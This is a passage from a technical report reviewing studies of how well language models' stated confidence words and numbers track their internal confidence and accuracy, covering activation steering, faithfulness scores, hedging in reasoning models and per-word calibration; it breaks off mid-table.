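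The wording of the final prompt doesn't seem to explain why the difference between predicting the choice and predicting correctness was larger for the phrases than for token probability. The prompt included a warning that some questions had no correct option and that it was "better to be safe than sorry". When Kumaran removed the warning, GPT-4o's abstention rate on SimpleQA fell from 72% to 35%, but the difference was still larger for the phrases in all eight combinations.

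#### Models that reason first

Kumaran repeated the experiment with four models that write out their reasoning: Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen 3 235B in its reasoning mode, Kimi K2 Think and gpt-oss-120b. The questions came from four sets, including Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard collection with free-text answers. The phrases predicted the choice better than they predicted correctness in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and question set, with a median difference of 0.16.

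These models rated their answers only with the ten phrases, so the experiment doesn't show whether reasoning brings words and numbers closer together. The test with remainders is also weaker here. Token probabilities were available for only seven combinations, and they were often a poor signal of correctness because a model that has finished reasoning has usually settled on its answer. In four of the seven, the phrases separated right from wrong answers better than token probability did. After Kumaran removed what token probability and correctness accounted for, the phrases kept a median of 87% of their power to predict the choice, but removing the effect of a poor measure of the evidence leaves more of that power in place.

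#### Changing the choice from inside

The results so far are correlations. To look for a cause, Kumaran examined the activations of Gemma 4, the numbers that pass between the network's layers. A simple classifier used the activations at the token right after the answer, before the model had received the request to choose. It predicted the later choice with an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.66 for whether the answer was right. A classifier using the activations at the end of the question, before the answer options, predicted the choice with an AUROC of 0.68, so most of the signal appeared after that point.

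The next experiment used activation steering, which means adding a fixed pattern to the activations while the model runs and observing how its behaviour changes. Kumaran built the pattern in three steps:

1. Average the activations after the answer for the 100 answers with the highest worded confidence, and subtract the average for the 100 with the lowest.
2. Build a second pattern in the same way from answers with high and low token probability.
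3. Remove from the first pattern everything that points in the same direction as the second.

The remaining pattern was specific to worded confidence. Kumaran added it at the last token of the prompt that asked for the choice, on 200 questions not used to build the pattern. Steering towards low confidence made Gemma 4 abstain more often. Steering towards high confidence had a smaller effect, probably because the model abstained on only about 15% of questions without steering. The pattern specific to token probability also changed how often the model abstained.

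An earlier study by the same group, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, showed that steering along a direction based on token probability changes how often a model abstains. The new experiment shows that the part of worded confidence unrelated to token probability can also influence the choice. The phrase and the choice could both come from the same internal state, so the experiment doesn't show that writing "Almost certain" makes the model stand by its answer. The evidence comes from one model and one set of questions. In Gemma 3, the patterns for worded confidence and token probability were too similar to separate.

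If the finding holds more widely, a high number or a strong phrase is a sign that the model will stick to its answer, but a much weaker sign that the answer is right.

### Lists, numbers and labels in translation

The format of the request can matter in tasks other than answering questions. Marashian, Palmer and von der Wense (2026), in *Speaking in Self-Assessing Tongues*, asked models how sure they were of individual words in a translation. Two open models, Aya23 and Llama3-70B, had produced the translations from English into Czech, Hindi, Japanese, Russian and Chinese, and human annotators had already marked the errors. For each model and language, the team used 100 translations to adjust the methods and 534 to test them.

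The team compared three formats. In the first, the model listed every passage it wasn't sure about. In the second, it gave each word a number from 0 to 1. In the third, it chose one of six labels for each word, from "very uncertain" to "very certain", which the team converted to 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. Each word had its own prompt, which didn't reveal that the model had written the translation. The team also repeated the number and label formats for single tokens, making five methods.

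The table shows averages over the five languages. F1 measures how well a method finds the words that annotators marked as wrong. It combines the share of flagged tokens that were wrong with the share of wrong tokens that the method flagged, and a perfect score is 1.

| Format | F1, Aya23 | F1, Llama3-70B | ECE, Aya23 | ECE, Llama3-70B | Correlation with token probability, Aya23 | Correlation with token probability, Llama3-70B |
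|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of doubtful passages | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Number per word | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.16 |
| Label per word | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Number per token | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.48 | 0.23 | −0.07 | 0.08 |
| Label per token | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.09 | −0.03 | −0.04 |
| Token probability | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.10 | | |

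None of the methods found errors well, though all beat random labelling, which scored 0.04 for Aya23 and 0.06 for Llama3-70B. Labels for whole words had the highest F1 in Llama3-70B but the lowest in Aya23. No format tracked token probability closely.

Labels had a much lower ECE than numbers in both models, but this doesn't show that the models judge better in words. Most of the translated text was correct, and Llama3-70B's confidence was generally too low, so any format that produced higher values would have had a lower ECE. The number prompt told the models to give about 0.2 or less when unsure and 0.8 or more when sure, while the label prompt gave no such guidance. The researchers also chose the numeric value for each label. Marashian and colleagues compared each format with the annotations and with token probability, but not with the other formats. Their results show that the formats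 perform differently on average, but not how often a label and a number disagree about the same word.

The models also used few of the numeric values available to them. Every number was a multiple of 0.1, and 96.8% of Aya23's numbers for whole words were multiples of 0.2, the values the team had assigned to the six labels.

### How much a coarse scale can explain

A scale of ten phrases can't separate answers as finely as a scale of 101 numbers, so many answers end up tied. Ties lower a rank correlation even when the words and numbers never put two answers in opposite orders. Part of the mismatch between words and numbers could therefore come from the coarser scale.

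It is possible to calculate how large this effect can be. Suppose one signal ranks all the answers without ties, and the other sorts the same ranking perfectly into groups. If the groups contain shares $p_1, p_2, \dots$ of the answers, then with many answers the highest possible Spearman correlation is

$$\rho_{\max} = \sqrt{1 - \sum_i p_i^3}$$

The coarse signal gives every answer in a group the same average rank, which removes the differences within the group. A group with a share *p* of the answers covers a share *p* of the ranks, so the variance of the ranks inside it is *p*² times the variance of the whole ranking. Because the group holds a share *p* of the answers, averaging its ranks removes a share *p*³ of the total variance.

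| Distribution of the coarse signal | Highest possible correlation |
|---|---|
| Ten steps, used equally often | 0.995 |
| Six steps, used equally often | 0.99 |
| Three words with shares of 40%, 40% and 20% | 0.93 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro's stated numbers, with 68.4% at exactly 100 | about 0.82 |
| Gemma 4's numbers on MMLU-Pro, with 98.6% at exactly 100 | about 0.20 |

Having only ten steps barely lowers the correlation if the model uses all of them, but using one step for most answers, the saturation described earlier, lowers it much more. Where the two rankings are related fairly evenly across the scale, ties multiply the correlation by roughly the figure in the table. A true correlation of 0.60 would come out at about 0.49 with Gemini's distribution, which is not enough of a drop to make strong agreement look like none. With Gemma 4's distribution, it would come out at about 0.12.

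Dai and Wang provide evidence that a confidence scale needs only about ten steps. The six main models they tested used only 15 to 28 different numbers on a scale from 0 to 100. Shortening the scale to 0–10 lowered metacognitive efficiency from 0.92 to 0.90 in GPT-5.2 and from 0.74 to 0.73 in Gemini 3.1 Pro. A 0–5 scale lowered it further, to 0.84 and 0.68 respectively.

The October 2026 study *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* asked five small Qwen2.5 models to state their confidence as a number from 0 to 100 and as one of five labels, from "certain" to "no idea". It set 0.60 in advance as the lowest rank correlation that would count as agreement, and found 0.126. However, 13,121 of the 15,000 numbers were 90 or higher. If all of these had been identical, the highest possible correlation with a signal without ties would have been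 about 0.58, so this clustering alone could have made the models miss the target. Any spread among the high numbers would raise that limit, and 0.126 is far below it in either case.

The same study also found a mismatch without relying on correlation. The models could answer a question or pass, scoring one point for a right answer, minus two for a wrong one and zero for passing. A model that is right with probability *p* can expect *p* − 2(1 − *p*) = 3*p* − 2 points from answering, so it should answer whenever *p* is above two thirds. At 90% confidence, it can expect 0.7 points. But the models passed on 26.8% of the questions where they had stated a confidence of 90% or more. These passes were inconsistent with the stated confidence, and a finer confidence scale would not change that.

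In a new experiment, the simplest check that can separate the effect of the scale from real disagreement is to sort the words and the numbers separately, from lowest to highest, and correlate the sorted columns. This gives the highest correlation that the two distributions allow, even when both have ties. An observed correlation of 0.40 is poor if that limit is 0.95 but fairly good if it is 0.45.

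Researchers can also group the stated numbers into the same ten ranges as the phrases and calculate the correlation again. If the result barely changes, the finer number scale wasn't the cause of the mismatch. Asking for the number twice, with slightly different wording, shows how consistent the numbers themselves are. If the two sets of numbers correlate at only 0.50, words and numbers couldn't be expected to correlate much more strongly, even if both came from a single judgement.

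Another option is to ignore ties. Among pairs of answers that differ in both word and number, the researcher calculates the share that the words and numbers put in the same order. Chance alone would give about half. It's also important to publish the number of usable pairs. Gemma 4's 296 numbers on MMLU-Pro form 43,660 pairs, but 292 of the numbers are identical, so at most 1,174 pairs (2.7%) can be used.

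## Comparing words with internal confidence

A stated number is also a report by the model, so even a perfect match between "likely" and "70%" wouldn't show that either reflects the model's internal confidence. Researchers test this by comparing the words with the model's token probabilities or with how often its sampled answers agree.

### An early test with six levels

In *Confidence Under the Hood*, Kumar, Morabito and colleagues (2024) ran an early test of this kind on six models, including the original GPT-3 and a 2023 version of GPT-4. The models answered multiple-choice questions from five datasets covering common sense, riddles and school science. The measure of internal confidence was the normalised token probability of the chosen option.

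In a second prompt, the team showed the model the question, the options and the answer, and asked how certain it was that the answer was right. They attributed the answer to "a language model" to discourage the model from favouring its own work. The model picked one of six levels, each with a fixed score: 1.0 for "very certain", 0.8 for "fairly certain", 0.6 for "moderately certain", 0.4 for "somewhat certain", 0.2 for "not certain" and 0 for "very uncertain".

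GPT-4 had the highest rank correlation between its words and its internal confidence, averaging 0.42 and ranging from 0.35 to 0.47 across the question sets. A version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further on human feedback averaged 0.33, an earlier instruction-tuned version 0.16, and the original GPT-3 about zero. Two small open models, Zephyr-7B and Phi-2, also averaged about zero, partly because they often failed to do the task. When the prompt asked about one answer, Phi-2 replied with four of the confidence levels.

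Like other conversion tables, the fixed scores affect the gap between words and probabilities but not the rank correlation. Suppose a model chooses "very certain" for 70 answers and "fairly certain" for 30, and its token probabilities average 0.90. With the fixed scores, the words average 0.94, so the model sounds slightly overconfident. If the scores were instead the midpoints of six equal ranges, "very certain" would be 0.92 and "fairly certain" 0.75. The words would then average 0.87, and the model would sound slightly underconfident.

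The order of the levels is also an assumption. A model that consistently used "somewhat certain" for stronger beliefs than "moderately certain" would get a lower correlation, even though its words would be just as informative. Ties lower the correlation too. GPT-4 mostly chose the top two levels, and with a 70/30 split between two levels the highest possible correlation is about 0.79, so its 0.42 slightly understates how well its words match its internal confidence.

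Some of the mismatches in the study arise because the two signals measure different things. One question was "Where did you meet your best friend since Kindergarten?" GPT-4 chose "School" with a token probability of 0.99 but rated the answer "not certain". School is clearly the best option, but the model cannot know where a particular person met their best friend. Both signals are reasonable, yet the comparison counts them as a large disagreement.

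Kumar and colleagues also tested the GPT-3 version trained on human feedback with a numerical scale in place of the six levels. Averaged over the five question sets, the correlation with token probability was 0.31 for the numbers and 0.32 for the levels. In this model, words and numbers tracked token probability almost equally well.

### The faithfulness score

A rating from a list is not what a user normally sees. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, proposed a score for the hedges in the answer itself. It compares how sure each claim sounds with how consistently the model makes that claim:

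1. Split the answer into separate claims.
2. Estimate the decisiveness of each claim, which is the probability a reader would give it judging only by the wording. Yona and colleagues had Google's Gemini Ultra estimate this on a scale from 0 to 1.
3. Measure the sampled agreement for each claim by asking the question another 20 times.
4. Take the gap between decisiveness and sampled agreement, ignoring its direction, and average the gaps over all the claims.
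5. Subtract the result from 1.

For an answer with *n* claims, the formula is

$$\text{faithfulness} = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\text{decisiveness}_i - \text{agreement}_i\right|$$

Suppose a model writes, "Naypyidaw is the capital of Myanmar. I think it took over from Yangon in 2005." The first claim has no hedge, so its decisiveness is 1.0. Four of the 20 new replies contradict it, so its sampled agreement is 0.80 and the gap is 0.20. "I think" lowers the decisiveness of the second claim to, say, 0.65. Nine replies give another year, so its agreement is 0.55 and the gap is 0.10. The average gap is 0.15, so the answer scores 0.85.

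Without "I think", the second gap would be 0.45 and the score would drop to about 0.68. Too much hedging also lowers the score. If all 20 replies named Naypyidaw but the model wrote that it was "possibly" the capital, with a decisiveness of 0.40, the gap for that claim would be 0.60. Hedging too little and hedging too much lower the score equally for the same gap, although a user who acts on a false claim may well suffer more than one who checks a true claim unnecessarily.

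The score doesn't depend on whether Naypyidaw is the right answer. Yona and colleagues defend this by imagining a model trained on conspiracy forums that gives the same false answer every time. If it hedged heavily because the claim is probably false, the hedge would misrepresent the model's confidence. They also argue that models often can't tell their correct answers from their wrong ones, but can in principle always access their own uncertainty.

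The table below applies the same idea to the invented data from the start of the report, using each word's conversion value as its decisiveness.

| Probability word | Share of answers | Conversion value | Sampled agreement | Gap | Contribution, ignoring direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Almost certain" | 40% | 0.95 | 0.85 | +0.10 | 0.04 |
| "Likely" | 40% | 0.70 | 0.75 | −0.05 | 0.02 |
| "Possible" | 20% | 0.40 | 0.60 | −0.20 | 0.04 |
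| All answers | 100% | 0.74 | 0.76 | | 0.10 |

The average gap is 0.10, so faithfulness is 0.90. "Almost certain" overstates the model's confidence, and "possible" understates it. The probabilities its words express range from 0.40 to 0.95, while its sampled agreement ranges only from 0.60 to 0.85, so the words exaggerate the differences in its confidence.

The real score would probably be lower than 0.90, because the calculation compares one average per word rather than individual answers. If half of the "almost certain" answers had a sampled agreement of 1.0 and the other half 0.70, the average would still be 0.85, but the gaps for individual answers would be 0.05 and 0.25, which average 0.15 instead of 0.10.

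### Why the score averages over confidence levels

The simplest way to score a whole model is to average the faithfulness of all its answers, but this rewards models for being confident. A model that never hedges has a decisiveness of 1 on every answer, so its average faithfulness equals its average sampled agreement. It would score 0.95 on easy questions where it gives the same answer 95% of the time.

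Yona and colleagues sort the answers into ten equal ranges of sampled agreement, from 0–0.1 to 0.9–1. They average the faithfulness within each range and then average the ten results, so that every confidence level counts equally. They call this measure conditional mean faithful generation (cMFG), and later papers usually mean cMFG when they refer to a faithfulness score.

A model that always sounds sure scores about 0.05 in the lowest range, where its agreement is about 0.05, then 0.15 in the next range, and so on up to 0.95. These scores average 0.5, so the measure removes the advantage of easy questions. Papers use 0.5 as the score of a model whose words are unrelated to its confidence.

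That interpretation gives too much credit to models that hedge. The table shows the scores a model would get by using other fixed strategies on every question, regardless of its confidence.

| Strategy | Decisiveness | Faithfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| Never hedge | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| Always write "almost certain" | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| Always write "likely" | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Always sound half sure | 0.50 | 0.75 |
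| Sound sure to a random degree | Anywhere from 0 to 1 | 0.67 |

A model that sounds half sure every time scores 0.75, because the gap between its words and its internal confidence is never more than 0.5 and averages 0.25. Yona and colleagues list choosing a level of decisiveness at random as another strategy that scores 0.5, but this is true only if each answer sounds either completely sure or not sure at all.

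A rise from 0.5 to 0.7 can therefore mean that a model has started to match its hedges to its confidence, or just that it now writes "likely" in every answer. A rank correlation between decisiveness and sampled agreement can tell these cases apart, because constant hedging gives no correlation.

### How models score

Yona and colleagues tested two GPT and three Gemini models on questions about little-known films, books and people, and on questions that people had typed into Google. With a plain prompt, the models never hedged, even though they often gave conflicting answers to the same question, and they scored between 0.52 and 0.57. When the prompt told them to hedge if they were uncertain, the scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.70.

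The highest score, 0.70, came from Gemini Ultra on the questions about little-known subjects, and a model would score about the same by putting "likely" in every answer. Yona and colleagues plotted decisiveness against confidence for two of the best-scoring combinations and found only a weak relationship, with models hedging when they were confident and answering without hedging when they weren't. On the questions about little-known subjects, adding four example answers to the prompt raised GPT-4's score from 0.58 to 0.63 but lowered Gemini Ultra's from 0.70 to 0.53, so the gains depended heavily on the prompt.

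Telling the models to hedge also changed their answers. When asked who wrote the screenplay for *The Dress*, one model named Harold Pinter under the plain prompt but said "probably" Alex van Warmerdam under the hedging prompt. The hedge and the internal confidence therefore have to come from the same answer. The models declined to answer 10% of the time under the hedging prompt, compared with 1% under the plain prompt, and the scores leave those replies out.

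Newer models haven't improved much on this. In their May 2026 position paper on hallucinations, Yona and colleagues put the typical score of current leading models at 0.5 to 0.7 and conclude that the models' words match their internal confidence only weakly. The evidence supports this conclusion, though the range alone would also fit models whose words carry no information about their confidence.

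### Reasoning models

Models that write out their reasoning before answering produce far more hedges, such as "Wait, maybe" or "I'm not sure about this step". In June 2026, Gani, Meskin and colleagues tested whether these hedges track the model's internal confidence (*Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*). They tested seven models on up to 1,000 questions from each of five sets covering maths, science, law, expert knowledge and short mystery stories.

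They split each piece of reasoning into steps at the blank lines and had Gemini 2.5 Flash rate how sure each step sounded. They then measured the internal confidence of each step in three ways:

- **Sampling.** The model continued from the same point in its reasoning ten times, and a small model judged how many continuations were consistent with the original step.
- **Token spread.** This measure, called DeepConf, is high when the model gives one token nearly all the probability and its alternatives very little. The team divided the result by 8 to fit it to a scale from 0 to 1.
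- **Running confidence.** This measure, called RCC, combines token probabilities with the network's internal activations and carries some of the confidence from earlier steps over to later ones.

For the two main models, the average scores with the ordinary prompt were:

| Model | Sampling | Token spread | Running confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.73 |

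These scores are higher than the 0.5 to 0.7 of ordinary models, but the two can't be compared because Gani and colleagues changed the formula. Reasoning models rarely have low confidence by these measures, which would leave many of the ten ranges empty, so the new version averages only over the range of confidence that the model uses. If that range runs from 0.6 to 1, a model that never hedges scores about 0.8 instead of 0.5, so 0.78 may not be a good score.

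The three measures gave different results for the same text. In one legal question, QwQ-32B's reasoning sounded moderately sure, with an average decisiveness of 0.57. Its faithfulness was 0.87 by token spread, 0.75 by running confidence and 0.62 by sampling. Across all the steps, the rank correlation between decisiveness and confidence was 0.45 for token spread, 0.21 for running confidence and 0.16 for sampling. The division by 8 also makes the level of the token-spread measure partly the researchers' choice, like the fixed scores in the test by Kumar and colleagues. The rank correlations don't have this weakness, and they are also highest for token spread.

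Sampling can be misleading because it measures only whether the next step is stable. QwQ-32B took just three steps to reach a wrong answer about where a character would look for a logbook, and its sampling confidence was 1.00. DeepSeek-R1-8B took 147 steps to reach the right answer and had a sampling confidence of 0.54, probably because a long argument could continue differently at many points.

To isolate the effect of reasoning training, Gani and colleagues compared two ordinary models with versions trained on long reasoning texts. The table shows the results on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, with token spread as the measure of confidence.

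| Model | Average decisiveness | Average confidence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Llama 3.1 8B with reasoning training | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| Qwen2.5 7B with reasoning training | 0.58 | 0.82 | 0.68 |

Training on the hesitantly written texts made both models sound much less sure, but their internal confidence changed far less, and in Llama it rose slightly. The kind of training also matters. Qwen3-8B, a reasoning model, scored 0.55 on Humanity's Last Exam, while a version of the same base model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning scored 0.79.

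This contrasts with two 2025 studies, cited in the May 2026 position paper, that found reasoning models better at expressing their confidence. The results needn't conflict, because Gani and colleagues rated the language of the reasoning, where "maybe" can just mark a move to the next idea. A model that reasons hesitantly could still give a well-judged "likely" in its final answer. Gani and colleagues' results are therefore a reason not to treat hesitant reasoning as a measure of doubt.

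### Does a model have its own vocabulary?

The faithfulness score depends on how readers understand a word, so a model could use a word consistently and still score low. For example, it might use "perhaps" whenever its sampled agreement is around 0.9. Readers would misunderstand the word, but anyone who knew how the model used it could translate it into 0.9.

In May 2026, Liu and Cohan tested this with 13 models, from Qwen3-0.6B to GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The 11 question sets ranged from trivia to science exams and included tasks such as judging whether a text contains a made-up claim. They collected the hedges as described earlier, with "no hedge" as a separate category, and used 20 further replies to measure the sampled agreement of every sentence. They then averaged it for each word, model and task, without using human readings of the word. If "likely" appears in 50 of a model's sentences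 on a task, its value is the average sampled agreement of those 50 sentences.

A private vocabulary would have to meet three conditions. Each word would need roughly the same value on every task, different words would need clearly different values, and the words would have to stay in the same order. The values for Qwen3-32B on five of the tasks show how far this model is from meeting them:

| Word | PopQA (obscure facts) | SimpleQA (hard facts) | HaluEval (spotting made-up claims) | MMLU (mixed exams) | SciQ (science exams) |
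|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Probably" | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| "Likely" | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| "Presumably" | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| "Apparently" | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| "Might" | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| "Possibly" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

The model's internal confidence depends more on the task than on the word it uses. On PopQA, internal confidence varies by only 0.16 across the six words, while for "likely" alone it differs by 0.39 between SimpleQA and SciQ. "Possibly" on SciQ goes with higher internal confidence than "probably" on PopQA. Someone who learned from trivia questions that this model's "possibly" means about 50% confidence would greatly underestimate its confidence in its science answers.

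A likely reason is that the model is more confident on easier tasks and doesn't adjust its words to match. If it picked its hedges at random, every word's value on a task would be about the model's average confidence on that task. The SciQ column comes fairly close to that, with all six words between 0.86 and 0.99. The values also tended to rise with accuracy on the task. In seven of the 13 models, the correlation between a word's value and the model's accuracy across tasks averaged more than 0.6.

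#### The results for all 13 models

For each model, Liu and Cohan tested whether a word's value was stable by taking the value from one part of a question set and comparing it with the sampled agreement of single sentences containing that word. The sentences came either from another part of the same set or from a different set, and the error is the average gap. They measured how much the words' values differed within a task by dividing the standard deviation by the mean. They tested whether the words kept the same order across tasks by calculating the rank correlation between their values on pairs of tasks, once with "no hedge" in the list and once without it.

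| Model | Error, same task | Error, other task | Spread of values | Order, with "no hedge" | Order, without "no hedge" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0.76 | 0.03 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.90 | 0.36 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.70 | 0.41 |
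| GPT-5 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.88 | 0.27 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.68 | 0.80 |

Within a task, a word's value was off by 0.08 to 0.16 on average. On a different task, the error was larger for every model and roughly doubled for Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3-4B and GPT-5. The low error within a task doesn't prove that the words carry much information, because if nearly all of a model's sentences on a task have a sampled agreement close to 0.95, 0.95 is a good guess for any of them, whatever the word.

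The sampled agreement for a single answer can also be far from the average for the phrase it uses. GPT-5 wrote that it was "not completely sure" who had written the pilot episode of *Lost*. The sampled agreement for this answer was 0.80, while the phrase's average on that question set was 0.26.

The spread ranged from 0.08 to 0.29. When the average value is 0.80, a spread of 0.08 means that most words lie within about 0.06 of that average, so in the two Gemini 3 models the choice of hedge carries almost no information about confidence. Liu and Cohan regard the whole range as low. That seems too strict at the upper end, because a model that used "almost certain", "likely" and "possible" exactly at the values people give them in the pooled surveys (0.92, 0.655 and 0.464) would have a spread of 0.28. GPT-5 mini and Llama 3.1 8B reach that level, but their values shift between tasks.

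Within the Qwen3 family, the words' values were more stable in larger models but also less spread out. The error on other tasks fell from 0.26 in the smallest model to 0.13 in the largest, while the spread fell from 0.24 to 0.17. The larger models' words were more predictable partly because their values differed less from word to word.

Most models ranked their words consistently when the list included "no hedge", with an average correlation of 0.73 over the 13 models. Without "no hedge", the average fell to 0.39. The correlation dropped in 11 models, for example from 0.86 to 0.39 in Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.76 to 0.03 in Gemini 3 Flash.

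A simple calculation shows why a single category can matter so much. Suppose a model uses *m* hedges, their order is completely random on every task, and "no hedge" always has the highest value. The rank correlation between two tasks then averages

$$\frac{3}{m+2}$$

The formula gives a correlation of 0.60 with three hedges and 0.38 with six, even though it assumes the hedges have no stable order. It can't account for a correlation as high as 0.86 unless the list is very short, so some hedges probably do have a stable order. But much of the apparent consistency comes from the difference between hedging and not hedging.

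Llama 3.3 70B is an exception, since excluding the "no hedge" category raised its correlation from 0.68 to 0.80. The position of its unhedged sentences in the ranking probably varied, while its hedges stayed in order.

These patterns don't seem to come from rare words. Liu and Cohan repeated the analysis for five models, requiring at least 100 uses per word instead of ten, and the order with "no hedge" included barely changed. In Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, the correlation was 0.83 instead of 0.86.

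#### What is left of the objection

A model-specific conversion table would work only if it also had a separate column for each kind of task. A researcher can build that for a benchmark, but a user who asks about history, then chemistry, then a film can't know which column applies. So for most of these models, the words remain unreliable even if each model is allowed its own meanings for them. The idea that a model has its own consistent meanings best fits the two models whose hedges kept their order, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama 3.3 70B, but even their values drifted by about 0.2 on new tasks.

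The low faithfulness scores also come partly from needless caution about answers the model gives consistently. The gap between how people read a word and the model's internal confidence tended to be largest for words with high internal confidence. For example, when Qwen3-32B used "likely" on SciQ, it gave the same answer nearly every time (0.96), but most people would read the word as roughly 0.65 to 0.80.

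A better faithfulness score doesn't guarantee more informative words either. Liu and Cohan tested four models with a prompt, adapted from Liu and colleagues, that raises the score by telling the model it is good at sensing its own uncertainty. The prompt reduced the spread in all four, and in Llama 3.1 8B the spread fell from 0.29 to 0.13.

For most models, it is safest to infer from a hedge only that the model is less consistent about that claim than about one it states plainly, and to give little weight to whether the hedge is "probably" or "possibly". Even that inference can be wrong. In GPT-5's answers on SciQ, sentences with "most likely" had an average sampled agreement of 0.81, compared with 0.74 for plain sentences.

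## Comparing words with accuracy

A model whose words match its internal confidence can still mislead users, because it may repeat a wrong answer as consistently as a right one. Users deciding whether to act on an answer mostly need to know how often the model is right when it uses a given probability word. Measuring this requires questions with known answers.

### From answers to accuracy per word

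1. Have the model answer the questions and record the probability word in each answer, with "no hedge" as its own category.
2. Mark each answer right or wrong, leaving out refusals and requests for more information.
3. For each word, divide the number of right answers by the number of answers containing the word, and calculate the margin of error.
4. Compare this accuracy with the word's value in a conversion table.

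The second step is easy to get wrong. In *Wrong with Confidence*, two raters agreed closely on which answers were correct, but both had marked many replies as errors when they only asked for missing information. The team had to relabel 247 replies. Replies that ask for information can contain hedges such as "I'm not sure", so counting them as errors can make hedges look like better predictors of mistakes than they are.

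The invented data from the start of the report give these results:

| Probability word | Answers | Correct | Accuracy | 95% interval | Conversion value | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Almost certain" | 80 | 60 | 75% | 65–83% | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| "Likely" | 80 | 44 | 55% | 44–65% | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| "Possible" | 40 | 14 | 35% | 22–50% | 0.40 | 0.05 |

Every word's value is higher than the accuracy of the answers that use it. The gaps, weighted by each word's share of the answers, average 0.15, which is the expected calibration error (ECE) calculated earlier.

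The intervals come from Wilson's formula, which works better than the usual plus-or-minus margin for small groups. For a word with accuracy *p* in *n* answers, the limits are

$$\frac{p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96$$

With 40 answers, the true accuracy of "possible" could be from 22% to 50%. That range includes the conversion value of 0.40, so these data can't show that the word is overconfident. Narrowing the margin to ±5 points would take about 350 uses of the word, or 1,750 answers from a model that uses it in a fifth of its answers. For "almost certain", the conversion value is far outside the interval. For "likely", the conclusion depends on which conversion table is used, since 0.70 is above the interval but the pooled human value of 0.655 is right at its edge.

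Small groups also inflate the gap. Even if answers called "possible" were right 40% of the time in the long run, the measured accuracy in samples of 40 answers would differ from 40% by about 6 points on average. The 5-point gap in the table is therefore no larger than we would expect from chance.

The most thorough test of accuracy per word is a 2025 study of seven models by Liu and colleagues. For a word that is right about 85% of the time, they put the margin of error at about 23 points with 10 uses, 10 points with 50 and 5 points with 200. For a word that is right half the time, the margins are 31, 14 and 7 points.

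### Overstated accuracy and poor separation

Measuring how often a model is right when it uses each probability word can reveal two faults. A word can overstate the model's accuracy, as "almost certain" does when the answers it describes are right only 75% of the time. The words can also fail to separate right answers from wrong ones, so that "almost certain" and "possible" answers are right about equally often. A new conversion table can correct the first fault by assigning 75% to "almost certain", but no table can correct the second, because the words don't indicate which answers are more likely to be right.

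The Brier score introduced earlier, where lower is better, splits into parts that measure these faults separately:

$$\text{Brier} = \bar a(1-\bar a) \;-\; \sum_w s_w (a_w - \bar a)^2 \;+\; \sum_w s_w (c_w - a_w)^2$$

Here $\bar a$ is the accuracy over all answers, and each word *w* has a share $s_w$ of the answers, an accuracy $a_w$ and a conversion value $c_w$. The first term depends only on how often the model is right. The second lowers the total when the words' accuracies differ, and the third raises it when conversion values don't match accuracy. For the invented data, the result is 0.242 − 0.022 + 0.026 ≈ 0.245 (the rounded terms add up to 0.246).

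Ignoring the words and assigning every answer a probability of 59% would score 0.242, slightly better than using the conversion values, even though the words do carry information. Replacing those values with the measured accuracies removes the third term and lowers the score to about 0.220. If the answers given with each of the three words were right 59% of the time, no conversion table could score below 0.242.

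#### Early results

*Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) shows what assigning new values to probability phrases can and can't correct. Models answered questions and chose a phrase from a fixed list running from "Almost certain" to "Almost no chance". The team first gave each phrase a value from a survey of 123 people on social media. They then replaced that value with the model's accuracy when it used the phrase, measured on four fifths of the questions, and tested the new values on the remaining fifth. Phrases that a model rarely used kept their survey values. The table shows the results for GPT-4.

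| Questions | ECE, human values | ECE, fitted values | AUC, human values | AUC, fitted values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
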